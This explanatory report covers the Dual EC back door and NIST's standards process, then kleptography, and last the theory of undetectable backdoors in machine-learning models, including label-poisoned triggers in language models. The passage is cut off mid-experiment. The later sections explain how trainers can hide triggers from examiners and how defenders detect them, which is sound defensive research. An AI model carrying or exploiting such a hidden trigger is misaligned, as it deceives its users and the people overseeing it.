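NIST had no experts in elliptic curves. In an internal draft that researchers later obtained, Kelsey left notes asking for help with the passages on Dual EC. "I'm really blowing smoke here," he wrote in one, and in another he hoped that "one of the NSA guys" could look the text over. He and his colleagues were short of time and concentrated on the generators they understood. NIST therefore relied mainly on the NSA for advice about an algorithm that the NSA had supplied.

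There were good reasons to trust the NSA's advice. In the 1970s the agency had helped change the internal design of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and years later academic cryptographers discovered that the change protected it against a powerful attack they had not known about. The NSA had also corrected a weakness in an early NIST hash function. But it had pressed for a shorter DES key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every key. This mixed record reflected the agency's two jobs, protecting American communications and intercepting foreign ones.

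The law required NIST to consult the NSA but left the decision with NIST. A 1989 memorandum between the two agencies was less clear. It allowed either agency to take a disagreement to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and potentially the president, and it barred action until the dispute was resolved. Felten thinks it would have been improper to read this as an NSA veto. None of the visitors reported that the NSA had invoked the memorandum over Dual EC.

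NIST also told the visitors that it had hesitated to change the algorithm because the Department of Defense was already using it. Preneel finds this argument very weak. Two computers need the same cipher to communicate, but they can generate their random numbers in different ways, so NIST could have permitted new points without breaking existing products. Bernstein and colleagues add that NIST could have recommended a new Q and kept the NSA's as an option for devices that already had it.

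The committee's habits made it harder to refuse the NSA. In a 2015 talk, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey says the X9 editors were insular and "ignored or minimized" outside criticism, while Dual EC had a champion among them. Felten observes that committees that work by compromise often accept a proposal with one determined backer if it seems harmless. That may be tolerable in a voluntary industry body, but NIST was supposed to exercise its own judgement when it adapted the X9 text, and Felten thinks it accepted too much of that text without question.

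Outsiders were badly placed to make up for this. NIST obtained special permission to post the X9 draft before the 2004 workshop but removed it afterwards, and Kelsey has said that "public review" of ANSI standards was "not very public". Kelsey and his colleague Elaine Barker were the NIST standard's official authors. Project Bullrun's *Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014) contrasts this with Kelsey's later statement that P and Q came ultimately from the designers of Dual EC at the NSA. Schneier knew by November 2007 that the NSA had championed the algorithm, but someone reading only the standard would not have learned that its constants came from an agency with an interest in breaking encryption.

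Poor records also weakened the review. Steve Lipner, a Microsoft security engineer among the visitors, found no clear record that NIST had considered each objection, resolved it and explained why. NIST's April 2014 compilation of public comments on the December 2005 draft included neither of the papers on bias. Gjøsteen's paper had arrived after the deadline, but NIST had acted on other late comments, including one that Johnson sent on 31 March.

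Missing authors' names and paywalled drafts can explain why outsiders were slow to notice a problem, but not why the committee approved Dual EC, since the warnings had reached it. Trust in the NSA and lack of expertise explain the approval better. The poor records made it easier to act on that trust, because nobody had to write down a reason for dismissing Ferguson's objection.

### Certification and the RSA contract

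The standard included instructions for generating new points, which looked like a concession to the critics, but it advised against using them. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* (2014) quotes the standard's advice to use the listed points "to avoid using potentially weak points", but the listed points were themselves the weak ones if the NSA had kept d.

Products that needed certification under FIPS 140-2, the government's security standard for encryption products, had to include the listed points. This stricter rule was already in the X9 draft of June 2004, and the committee left it unchanged when it added the section on alternatives. A company that replaced the points because of the warnings could therefore lose customers who required a certificate. Custom points were also risky. Preneel and Felten both note that a manufacturer, or a dishonest employee of one, could choose points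 for which they knew the matching d.

Certification helped spread the algorithm. Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) counted 401 certified implementations of the standard at the end of August 2013. Of these, 66 included Dual EC, and six of those had no other generator. Most products that offered Dual EC may never have used it, since their makers could choose a faster generator.

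RSA Security's BSAFE library used Dual EC by default. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that set this default. Many programmers never change defaults, so a default can put a slow generator into products whose makers would not have chosen it. If the report is right, the NSA wanted the algorithm in commercial use and not just in the standard, though the payment does not show that RSA knew of a back door.

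### Disclosure and removal

On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on the NSA's SIGINT (signals intelligence) Enabling programme. According to a leaked document, its aims included inserting vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems and influencing standards. The *Times* wrote that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness Shumow and Ferguson found.

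NIST reopened the standard for comment five days later and recommended that people stop using Dual EC in the meantime. RSA gave its customers similar advice less than two weeks afterwards, according to Threatpost. NIST considered generating new points, which might have met the objection, but the comments showed that the public had lost confidence in the algorithm. NIST decided to remove it, with no transition period for existing users. It took Dual EC out of the draft in April 2014 and published the final version, *SP 800-90A Rev. 1* (2015), on 24 June 2015, more than ten years after Kelsey's email to Johnson.

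Between August 2007 and September 2013, NIST's opinion of the NSA changed, but the mathematical case against Dual EC did not get stronger. Kelsey said in December 2013 that the disclosures had put the committee's earlier discussions "in an entirely new light". NIST would not have needed a leak to decide if it had judged the algorithm by the back door it made possible.

The affair also damaged confidence in NIST's other work. In *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, Kostyuk and Landau (2022) describe NIST as the de facto international source of cryptographic standards and find that the discovery of the back door made some governments and companies more eager to develop their own.

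### The NSA's explanation and the limits of the evidence

Richard George, technical director of the NSA's defensive branch from 2003 to 2011, gave an innocent explanation for Dual EC in the same talk where he doubted that the attack was practical. He said the NSA wanted to use Dual EC itself and needed it in the standard to do so. He said he had told the standards writers that nobody else would choose it because "it looks ugly, it's really slow". Other people could use any points they liked, he said, as long as the NSA's points stayed in.

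Some of the record fits this account. The Department of Defense was already using the algorithm, and the NSA told the committee that others could generate their own points. In 2007, Schneier also wondered why anyone would plant a back door in such an obvious place, in an algorithm too slow to attract users. But George's account does not explain why the NSA told Johnson to keep quiet about a safer way of choosing Q, or why the agency would pay RSA to make Dual EC the default if it expected nobody else to use it. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on either point, or on the certification rule.

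The documents and NIST's own admissions establish that the NSA supplied Dual EC with its points, that the committee knew about both defects before approval, and that NIST kept the points in deference to the NSA. The claim that the NSA kept d and intended to use it is an inference. Felten considers a deliberate back door "highly likely", and fellow visitor Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, considers it almost certain. Both judgements are reasonable, given the NSA's conduct and the stated aims of its programme, but nobody has produced d. In 2007 Schneier also raised the possibility that a single employee had kept d, or that nobody had.

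NIST's role is harder to judge. Felten believes its staff acted in good faith, and NIST's director told Congressman Alan Grayson that the agency would not deliberately weaken a standard. Preneel concludes that NIST was negligent but says he had too little information to decide whether it was complicit, or whether the NSA had pressured its staff or managers. The visitors worked quickly and relied mainly on NIST's presentations. The NSA was still reviewing its correspondence with NIST for release, and it sent nobody to the visitors' main meeting.

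### What the visitors recommended

Felten considered several ways NIST could have dealt with the back door. It could have generated new points at random in a public ceremony, so that everyone could see that nobody had chosen them. It could have listed no points and told each user to generate their own. The best option, if the algorithm had to stay, was to pass each output through a one-way function before releasing it, so that an attacker would have to reverse that function before using d.

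New official points from the ceremony would remove the NSA's possible access, but a manufacturer could still swap in its own points. The redesign's one-way function would make knowing d useless to anyone. Felten concluded more generally that NIST should design standards to resist back doors technically. Where that is impossible, a standard should disclose the risk and explain how to reduce it. He recommended removing Dual EC itself.

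Other visitors focused on how NIST makes decisions. The table lists some of their proposals alongside the changes NIST announced in February 2015 and Kelsey described in his talk.

| Problem | Proposal in 2014 | NIST's response |
|---|---|---|
| Too few experts | Rivest: at least two cryptographers for each standard, or about 40 to begin with | An extra $6 million for cryptographic work |
| Hidden NSA influence | Rivest: put all communication about standards in writing and on the public record | Name all co-authors, and publish the NSA's comments on drafts unless the law forbids it |
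| Objections that nobody answered | Lipner: log and resolve each one, as software teams do with bugs | Publish comments and answer every one |
| Constants of unknown origin | Lipner: allow none that NIST cannot explain | Require public review and analysis of algorithms from the NSA |
| Conflicts of interest | Ellen Richey, of Visa: seek a second or independent review of contributions from conflicted parties | Follow agency-wide procedures and train staff |
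| No way to challenge a decision | Fran Schrotter, of ANSI: set out any right of appeal, and consider audits | Hear appeals about whether NIST followed its process, but not about the content of a standard |

The advisory board wrote that NIST may seek the NSA's advice but must be able "to assess it and reject it when warranted". NIST agreed to revise its memorandum with the NSA, but in its point-by-point reply it did not take up Felten's rule about resisting back doors by design.

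Several visitors also recommended wider use of open competitions, in which cryptographers from many countries submit designs and try to break one another's. One such competition had produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects much of the world's data. NIST agreed to use competitions where experts had not yet settled on the best approach, but warned that they take a long time and a lot of staff. Preneel acknowledged that NIST could not run one for every standard. He thought it had published so many documents that outside researchers could no longer keep up with them all, and he advised it to publish fewer.

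In his 2015 talk, Kelsey said the new procedures might help prevent another Dual EC, but that "mostly they're not enough". The history supports him. A rule that NIST must answer every comment would have required a reply to Ferguson in 2005, but an editor who trusted the NSA could have replied that a back door was unlikely and kept the algorithm.

Kelsey put more weight on changing the culture at NIST, hiring independent experts and dealing with the NSA differently. He also wanted standards bodies to recognise that well-funded attackers might target them from within. He said these bodies were used to members trying to steer a standard towards their own patents, but much less used to members who might want to weaken it.

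## What does kleptography prove about hidden trapdoors and their remedies?

Kleptography starts from the possibility that the supplier of a cryptographic product wants to weaken it, which Kelsey said standards bodies were not used to considering. Researchers in this field have proved that a supplier can leak a user's secrets through almost any encryption program that makes random choices, and that the user cannot detect the leak by studying the program's output. They have also found remedies, which differ mainly in what they require the user to trust, such as a small piece of software or a source of random numbers.

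### Messages hidden in random choices

In 1983 the mathematician Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners who want to plan an escape. The warden will carry their letters only if he can read them, but he lets each prisoner add a code that proves who wrote the letter. If making the code involves a random choice, one letter can have many valid codes. Prisoners who have agreed on a secret key in advance can pick each code so that it carries a second message for whoever has the key, while the warden sees a harmless letter with a valid code. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

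In kleptography, the supplier of a program sets up the channel and the user is in the warden's position. Russell, Tang and colleagues describe the general case in *Generic Semantic Security against a Kleptographic Adversary*. An honest program uses a secret bit s and returns a random output y, from which nobody can learn s. A saboteur replaces it with a program that contains a hidden string z. The altered program's output looks exactly like the honest program's to anyone who does not know z, but someone who does can usually work out s from y.

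The altered program does this by discarding some outputs. It generates a candidate, uses z to check which bit the candidate would convey, and tries again if the bit is wrong. The unaltered program could have produced any of the outputs that remain, so none of them is evidence of tampering.

### A back door that only its maker can use

If a saboteur hides z inside a program, anyone who takes the program apart can find z and read every user's secrets. In 1996 Adam Young and Moti Yung showed how to avoid this risk. The US government was promoting Capstone, a sealed encryption device whose workings users had to take on trust, and Young and Yung asked what the maker of such a device could do to its customers. They called their answer a "secretly embedded trapdoor with universal protection", using "trapdoor" for the back door as a whole. The following year they introduced the name kleptography.

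Their definition requires that nobody without the maker's secret have a practical way to tell the altered device's output from that of an unaltered one. The output must also contain the user's secret in a form that only the maker can read. An engineer who takes the device apart may learn that the back door exists and how it works, but must still be unable to recover any user's past or future keys.

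Public-key encryption provides the protection against engineers. The device contains the maker's public key, uses it to encrypt the user's secret, and disguises the result as a random number that it would have published anyway. Only the maker has the private key. Young and Yung built a version that generated keys for RSA encryption. Its speed compared well with that of PGP, a popular encryption program, so slowness would not have revealed the back door.

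Dual EC meets most of this definition. Only the holder of d can use the back door, and studying the published design does not reveal d. But Dual EC's output does not look entirely normal, because anyone can detect the bias that Gjøsteen reported.

A better-designed generator would not have had that flaw, as Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues showed in *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators*. They treat Dual EC as a form of public-key encryption in which each output encrypts the generator's next state and d decrypts it. They proved that any public-key encryption method whose encrypted messages look random can be the basis of a generator with a back door and no detectable bias, and that any such generator can be turned into a public-key encryption method.

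This equivalence also helps defenders a little. Cryptographers have no practical way to build public-key encryption from ordinary ciphers and hash functions alone, so a back door of this kind needs slower and more conspicuous mathematics, such as Dual EC's calculations with points on a curve. Dodis and colleagues suggest that this is why nobody has reported such a back door in a generator made only from ciphers and hash functions.

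The holder of d can predict only later outputs. Dodis and colleagues also defined a back door in which one output reveals any other, earlier or later. A year later, *Backdoors in Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Degabriele, Paterson and colleagues, 2016) showed that a saboteur could build even stronger back doors than Dodis and colleagues had envisaged.

### The danger of choice

The Snowden disclosures revived interest in kleptography, which some cryptographers had dismissed as far-fetched. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Yeh (2025) divides it into the traditional kleptography of Young and Yung and newer work on algorithm-substitution attacks. The two branches assume different kinds of attacker and developed different definitions, and Yeh proposes one that covers both.

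*Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) founded the newer branch. In the attack it describes, an agency replaces the encryption program inside a product such as a web browser. The attack succeeds if the agency can learn something from the encrypted messages and users who know their own keys, but not the agency's, cannot tell the replacement from the original.

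Bellare and colleagues studied symmetric encryption, in which the sender and receiver share one key. Many such methods begin each message with a fresh random value, often 128 bits long, so that identical messages look different once encrypted. A specification can require the program to choose this value at random, but nobody can confirm from the outside that it did. An altered program can instead send an encrypted copy of the user's key, which looks just as random. Bellare and colleagues explain how a saboteur could use such attacks against three widely used systems, TLS, IPsec and SSH. They call the problem "the danger of choice" and blame it partly on standards that leave options open to suit manufacturers or settle political disputes.

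Their remedy removes the program's choice of random value by using a count of the messages so far, which the sender and receiver each keep. Identical messages still look different when encrypted, but each combination of key, message and count now has only one encrypted version that the receiver's software will decrypt correctly. An altered program has to send that version or risk discovery. If it always does, its output is identical to the unaltered program's, and the agency learns nothing from its secret key.

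This proof assumes that the altered program always encrypts messages correctly. *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance* (Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering, 2015) showed that relaxing this assumption even slightly changes the guarantee. An altered program could encrypt every message correctly except one chosen in advance by the agency, and give away the key when it receives that message. This is the cryptographic equivalent of a planted trigger. If the chosen message is a random string of 128 bits, a user who tries a trillion random messages has less than one chance in 10<sup>26</sup> of finding it.

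The proof also covers only part of a working system. It assumes that the key was generated honestly, which requires random choices. A program could still leak the key through tiny delays between messages, or through another part of the connection, as Dual EC did in TLS. In *Subverting Decryption in AEAD*, Armour and Poettering altered the decryption program to attack schemes that earlier researchers had thought resistant. Colombo and Vizár (2025), in *(Im)Possibility of Symmetric Encryption against Coordinated Algorithm Substitution Attacks and Key Exfiltration*, were the first to analyse an agency that alters programs and steals keys at the same time.

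### Testing before use and monitoring in use

A user who cannot remove every random choice can have someone test the program. Alexander Russell, Qiang Tang, Moti Yung and Hong-Sheng Zhou call the tester a watchdog. An offline watchdog tests each component once, before anyone uses it, by sending it inputs and comparing the outputs with the specification. An online watchdog also sees the messages the system exchanges during use. Some proposals need a watchdog that can also see secret internal information.

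Russell and colleagues set out to get by with an offline watchdog. They call a design secure if, whatever programs a saboteur supplies, at least one of two quantities comes out in the user's favour:

- detection = |Pr(alarm for the supplied programs) − Pr(alarm for honest programs)|
- advantage = |Pr(the saboteur correctly guesses an encrypted bit) − 1/2|

Here Pr means probability. The saboteur may cheat, but any cheating that gives them a useful advantage must carry a large enough chance of detection to matter.

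A single round of tests doesn't need a high chance of exposing the fault, because the watchdog can repeat the tests. If each round has one chance in a thousand of exposing it, about 4,600 rounds give a 99% chance. But the watchdog needs a rough estimate of how rare the fault might be to decide how many rounds are enough.

Testing works best on a component that makes no random choices, because each input has one right answer. It works badly on a component that makes random choices, since a subliminal channel leaves nothing odd to find. It also works badly on one that waits for a rare trigger. Online monitoring might catch a triggered program, but by then the program may already have leaked the secret, and somebody has to keep collecting and checking the traffic. Reading the source code can also miss sabotage. Bellare and colleagues point out that few experts review large cryptographic libraries,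 and that a saboteur could alter the compiler, which turns source code into a working program.

The watchdog also needs a sound specification to test against. A faithful copy of Dual EC would have passed every test, because the back door was in the specification. The watchdog must also prevent the saboteur from changing the expected answers. At Juniper, the intruder changed the self-test's expected answer along with Q.

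### Splitting a component into parts

Since the trouble comes from random choices, Russell and colleagues separate them from the rest of the system. One part produces random numbers. A second part takes those numbers as input and makes no random choices of its own, so an offline watchdog can compare the second part with its specification.

Hashing the output of a subverted random number generator does not stop it from leaking secrets. The generator can calculate the hash too, so it can keep drawing numbers until the hashed result conveys the bit it was designed to leak. Russell and colleagues proved that a single generator defeats the strongest kind of public-key encryption this way, even if the hash function is perfect and nobody has tampered with it.

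They therefore run two generators separately and hash the two outputs together. Neither generator has access to the other's output, so neither can control the result, even if both come from the same dishonest supplier and contain the same back door. However, Northeastern University's *Immunizing Backdoored PRGs* proves that simple ways of combining backdoored generators, such as XOR, which adds two streams of bits without carrying, do not work in its setting.

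Russell and colleagues proved that their design protects public-key encryption of single bits even when the saboteur supplies every cryptographic component. A single bit allows only two possible messages, too few to hide a trigger among. For longer messages, the user also needs a trusted component, a simple XOR operation, to mix random bits into each message before encrypting it. The saboteur then can't choose exactly what reaches the encryption program, so a trigger is very unlikely to reach it.

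The design assumes that its parts cannot communicate secretly. Separate virtual machines or the protected areas of some processors can isolate them, but the user has to trust whatever keeps the parts separate and combines their results. Russell and colleagues say that all the earlier defences also depended on some isolation, though not always explicitly. Their proof also treats the specified hash function as ideal, meaning that its results are completely unpredictable until someone calculates them, which is not quite true of any real hash function.

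### Hashing the output

Standards and certification rules may leave a user no choice of generator. For Dual EC, Felten suggested passing each output through a one-way function before anyone saw it. Dodis and colleagues studied this kind of remedy, which they call an immunizer, and found that whether it works depends on when the generator's designer learns about it.

The remedy fails if the designer knows the exact hash function in advance. The designer can then make a generator that leaks its state one bit at a time through the hash, by the same method of discarding unsuitable outputs. This works even if the hash function is ideal and the user throws away much of each output. Felten's suggestion could still have helped with Dual EC, because that back door was already in place and relied on seeing nearly all of an x-coordinate. It would not protect a future standard whose designer could plan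 around the hash.

Adding a salt, a random value that the user mixes into the hash, solves this problem. The saboteur must not know the salt while designing the generator but may learn it afterwards. The proof relies on the generator having to look random to everyone else. Anyone could notice if different starting values produced the same outputs too often, so the outputs must vary a good deal. Even the saboteur therefore cannot predict them well before seeing any, and hashing them with a salt that was unknown when the generator was designed makes the result look random to the saboteur too.

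The user must therefore have at least one random value that the designer could not influence. This is easy if the user can toss coins, but harder if the salt comes from the generator's manufacturer. Dodis and colleagues also considered keeping the salt permanently secret. This makes security easier to prove, but it gives every user another secret to protect and may not be practical.

Hashing can also limit what a dishonest program does when it generates keys. Russell and colleagues found that this is enough for some purposes, such as digital signatures, but the program can still leak at least one bit.

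### Reverse firewalls

Simmons's warden could have defeated the prisoners by replacing the random part of each code with a choice of his own. Similarly, a reverse firewall sits between a suspect program and the network and alters the random part of every message. This preserves the intended meaning but destroys anything the program hid in its random choices.

This works only if the encryption method lets someone without the key turn one encrypted message into a different, equally valid one with the same content. Some public-key methods allow that, but many do not. The scheme of Bellare and colleagues rules it out because each message has only one encrypted version, so a designer cannot combine all the remedies in a single system.

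The firewall also needs random numbers that the saboteur does not control, and Russell and colleagues object that it is unclear where a user would get them. The firewall must process every message for as long as the system is in use, whereas an offline watchdog tests the components once. But the firewall can protect a wide range of tasks without anyone having to examine the suspect program.

### Constants above suspicion

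Testing and reverse firewalls guard against a dishonest program, but Dual EC's suspicious number was in its specification. Designers try to prevent such suspicion by taking constants from a source that they apparently could not have influenced, such as the digits of π. These constants are called "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers", after the magician who shows an empty sleeve before a trick. The hash function MD5 uses values of the sine function, and its successor SHA-1 uses square roots of small numbers.

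The idea became important for elliptic curves in 1999, when NIST announced its curves. Each curve's coefficient b came from hashing a published seed, which showed that nobody had chosen b directly, but NIST did not explain the seeds. The cryptographer Michael Scott wrote on an internet forum that if one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency could have tried a million seeds until it found one. He would have preferred digits of π, and asked, "Do they want to be distrusted?" A German group called Brainpool later produced curves from π and e, the base of natural logarithms.

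In *How to manipulate curve standards*, a mock guide for saboteurs, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) tested how much protection these methods give. They knew of no secret weakness, so they used a visible mark in its place, the hexadecimal (base-16) string BADA55. If they could produce a respectable-looking curve containing the mark, a saboteur could produce one with a similarly rare weakness.

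"How to Manipulate Curve Standards" begins with curves published without explanation, like those from French and Chinese government agencies. A single processor core took 78 minutes to find a curve that passed the public security tests and consisted largely of repetitions of the string BADA55. The paper then imitates NIST's method of hashing a seed. A seven-hour search on 41 graphics processors found a seed that gave a coefficient starting with BADA55EC, which happens by chance about once in four billion tries.

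Constants like π should have stopped them, since nobody can try a million versions of π. But a designer can choose among many procedures. Bernstein and colleagues listed 17 natural constants, including π, e, √2 and cos(1), and got 73 starting values by taking reciprocals and converting the results in different ways. They combined these with 10 versions of a modern hash function, six seed lengths, and several ways of storing, updating and shortening the seed:

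73 × 10 × 6 × 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 1,401,600 procedures

A computer cluster found several procedures that produced the mark within hours. The published example starts from cos(1) and comes with a sensible-sounding reason for each step. For example, earlier standards had used e, π and sin(1), so cos(1) would "increase the design diversity". A reader who saw only this procedure could not have known about the others.

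The team's revised version of *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) extended the analysis to Microsoft's rules for choosing curves, which favour the smallest suitable numbers. Those rules left enough choice to find a curve with a weakness that affects one curve in a hundred thousand, while Brainpool's left enough to find one with a weakness that affects one in a million. The revision accuses neither organisation of sabotage. It also mentions a program by another researcher, Aumasson, that generates nearly two million innocent-looking constants.

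A natural constant is therefore weak evidence unless one knows how many alternatives the designer could have tried. For NIST's curves, nobody could estimate that number until October 2026, when the seeds were found to come from the time of day. Until then, as Anthropic recounts, the best explanation was a recollection that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", which could have been worded in any number of ways. Valsorda calculates that even if the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it, it would have had about 30 bits of freedom, or a billion choices. The discovery therefore rules out the method Bernstein and Lange described in 2017 for exploiting 70 bits, a trillion times as many choices.

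A billion choices would still have been enough to find a curve with the one-in-a-million weakness that Scott imagined. But a weakness that common would affect an enormous number of curves, and cryptographers have found no sign of such a weakness in more than 25 years.

Certicom's method of hashing a piece of text gives only limited protection to a curve, but it would have been ample for the point Q in Dual EC. Had the NSA generated Q this way, it could have tried a billion texts and been no closer to knowing d for any of them.

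## Can a model carry a trigger that no examiner can find?

A dishonest trainer can hide a back door that no practical examination will find, at least in some kinds of classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in 2022 with two theorems, one for examiners with black-box access and one for those with white-box access. The trainer in these theorems controls more than the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) showed that an attacker who works only through the labels on training examples is in a weaker position, because a white-box defender with enough examples of the trigger can work out the rule behind it.

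### What "undetectable" means

Suppose an examiner receives a classifier and has to decide whether its trainer tampered with it. The examiner's advantage is the difference between the probability of an alarm for a tampered model and the probability for an honestly trained one. Russell and colleagues measure detection in the same way.

An examiner who always reports a back door has an advantage of zero, as does one who decides by tossing a coin. Goldwasser and colleagues call a back door undetectable if every efficient examiner has a negligible advantage. An examiner is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that measures the size of the problem. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or the inverse of any other fixed power of n as n grows. Cryptographers define secure encryption in much the same way. The definition does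 not specify how large n must be in practice.

In both theorems the trainer keeps a secret key. Anyone who has the key can take any input, change it slightly and get the classification they want, like the dishonest firm in the bank loan example.

### Testing from outside

The black-box theorem covers every method of training a classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved but almost all cryptography relies on. If they do, a trainer can add a back door to any classifier, and no efficient examiner without the key can find an input on which the original and the altered version differ. The altered version is therefore as accurate as the original, and more testing will not reveal the back door.

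Catching someone using the back door would not help much either. An outsider who has seen altered inputs, even altered versions of inputs they chose, cannot make a new one. If the bank discovered a hundred rigged applications, it could not rig another to show how the back door worked.

Under this theorem, an examiner with white-box access might notice that the trainer had added something to the network, but even with that access could not find an input that sets off the back door. Young and Yung's sealed encryption device had a similar property.

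Training a model further can leave a back door fully intact. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers as before but gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, leaves it unchanged. A user who tried to teach such a network something new would at least notice that the training had no effect.

### Reading the weights

The white-box theorem is more alarming but much narrower. It concerns random Fourier features, a method that produces a network with a single hidden layer. The method draws that layer's weights at random and keeps them fixed, so training sets only the weights that combine the layer's outputs. The theorem assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers rests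 on similar assumptions.

If the assumption holds, no efficient examiner can detect the back door, even one who has all the weights, the training data and the random numbers the trainer used. The trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for another kind of one-layer network, using a different assumption about how hard it is to find a hidden cluster in a large random graph.

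Modern language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their white-box result as a proof of concept and leave open whether such a back door could survive further training. The key is also less secure than the one in the black-box theorem, because anyone who learns how its owner altered one input can alter any other in the same way.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more basic problem with the lattice-based back door. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that outsiders could not detect it, but did not check whether outsiders could do as well without the key. Ordinary adversarial examples for the same model are easy to find and at least as strong as the ones the key provides, so the hidden key gives the trainer no power that other people lack.

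### Random numbers of unknown origin

A model's maker can choose a secret first and derive the published random weights from it, just as the maker of Dual EC could with the constant Q. An examiner who has the numbers therefore still needs to know where they came from.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with this. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that they drew the numbers properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, if at least one is honest. Hashing a piece of text, as Certicom proposed for Q, should also work.

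The client must also check that the trainer used those numbers and ran the agreed program. Cryptographic methods can prove this, but producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. These methods also suit only a client who knows which program to run and is renting computers to run it. A client who hires a firm for its expertise has no agreed program to check against, and Goldwasser and colleagues left that case for future work.

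Current practice is a long way from this. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) examined the random number generators in popular machine-learning software and found no consensus on how to choose a seed. Some programs used a fixed piece of text or the computer's clock, and developers often did not test whether the output had the right statistical properties. Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard, which finds the random functions in a software library and replaces insecure ones while the program runs. In the widely used library PyTorch, this slowed the program moderately, while continuous statistical testing slowed it a great deal.

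*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) cites Dual EC as a precedent and describes a similar attack, in which altering a library's random number generator distorted a procedure that certifies how well a model withstands small changes to its inputs. Three standard NIST tests detected all the altered generators when the sample was large enough. Such tests are worth running, but they would not flag the random numbers in the white-box theorem, which pass every efficient test if the lattice assumption is correct.

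Outsiders must not be able to guess the seed used to generate encryption keys, but a seed meant to protect against a dishonest trainer can be public, as long as the trainer had no say in it.

### Deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues designed a back door that does give its owner an advantage, and proved that it can exist in networks with many layers. The owner can take any input and produce a different one that the model treats as almost identical. In a security system, the owner might use this to make a dangerous item register as a harmless one.

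The guarantee covers networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must have random weights that training never changes, and must compress n input numbers into a smaller set of m. The later layers must neither stretch nor squash differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, like the brightness values in a digital photograph.

Under these conditions, even an examiner with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. If the first layer compresses n = 1,000,000 numbers into m = 100, this limit is about 0.01. The owner's advantage over everyone else grows exponentially with n/m if lattice problems are hard.

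In a more modest demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on small pictures of clothing, with a first layer that compressed 784 pixels into 256 numbers. For a layer of that size, the same formula gives about 0.57, so the theorem offers little assurance that an examiner would miss the back door. In separate tests on a single layer with 100 inputs, the owner's secret produced matches hundreds of millions of times closer than the best that three search algorithms found. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that a back door that strong would stay hidden from an examiner with unlimited computing. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient examiners would still miss it, but have not proved this.

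The conditions also exclude many useful models. A typical classifier ends by compressing its results into a few categories, which breaks the rule about later layers, so the demonstration used a network that produces a numerical summary of each picture instead. The owner also can't freely choose what the model outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues mention an extension of the 2022 work that covers some language models, but it depends on a form of program scrambling that is far too slow for practical use. Even the honest models in that work have to contain scrambled programs, so any of them would look odd beside an ordinary language model.

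### Rules that enter through the labels

These results involve different routes into a model, and the route matters a good deal. Kaneko lists six ways information can reach a model about a "trigger rule", his term for the test that decides whether an input is a trigger. The test may be as simple as checking for one word, or it may depend on the style of a whole passage.

| Route | What is known |
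|---|---|
| Labels on training examples | A white-box defender with enough labelled examples can learn the rule |
| A secret in the input when the model runs | A white-box defender can read it |
| Random numbers used in training | A back door can escape white-box detection in some networks |
| Direct changes to the weights | A back door can escape black-box detection in any classifier |
| Training inputs designed around a secret | Kaneko's proof does not apply |
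| An outside service that the model consults | Kaneko's proof does not apply, but a defender can control the connection |

His main theorem concerns the labels an attacker gives to training data. The attacker uses a rule to label each of m training inputs as a trigger or not, and pairs the triggers with some bad response. The theorem assumes that the training program, starting weights and random numbers do not depend on the rule, and that the training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the trigger must later work.

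If the attack succeeds, the finished model gives the bad response to most triggers and to few other inputs. Anyone who can run the model can therefore test whether an input is a trigger by checking whether it produces the bad response. The training program produced this test from m labelled examples, so it has learned the rule that distinguishes triggers from other inputs. A defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same program and get an equally good test.

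The error of the defender's test follows from how well the attack works:

error = (share of triggers missed) × Pr(trigger) + (share of false alarms) × Pr(not a trigger)

If the attack misses 10% of triggers, fires by mistake on 5% of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers, the defender's test is wrong 7.5% of the time.

If a rule is too hard for any efficient program to learn from examples, no efficient training program can install it through labels, because installing it that way would amount to learning it. Any rule that an attacker can plant through labels is therefore one that a defender can also learn from examples.

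Adding a secret key does not get around this. If the attacker includes the key in the input, a white-box defender can read it. If the key is in the weights, it can only have got there through the labels, and the same argument applies. The argument does not apply to the dishonest trainer in the white-box theorem, because the random numbers in that case depend on the secret.

### The experiment on four language models

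Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the bad response was a fixed hostile phrase. The learnable rule depended on whether the number in a single secret position was at least 512. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, in a way that the usual training methods cannot learn.

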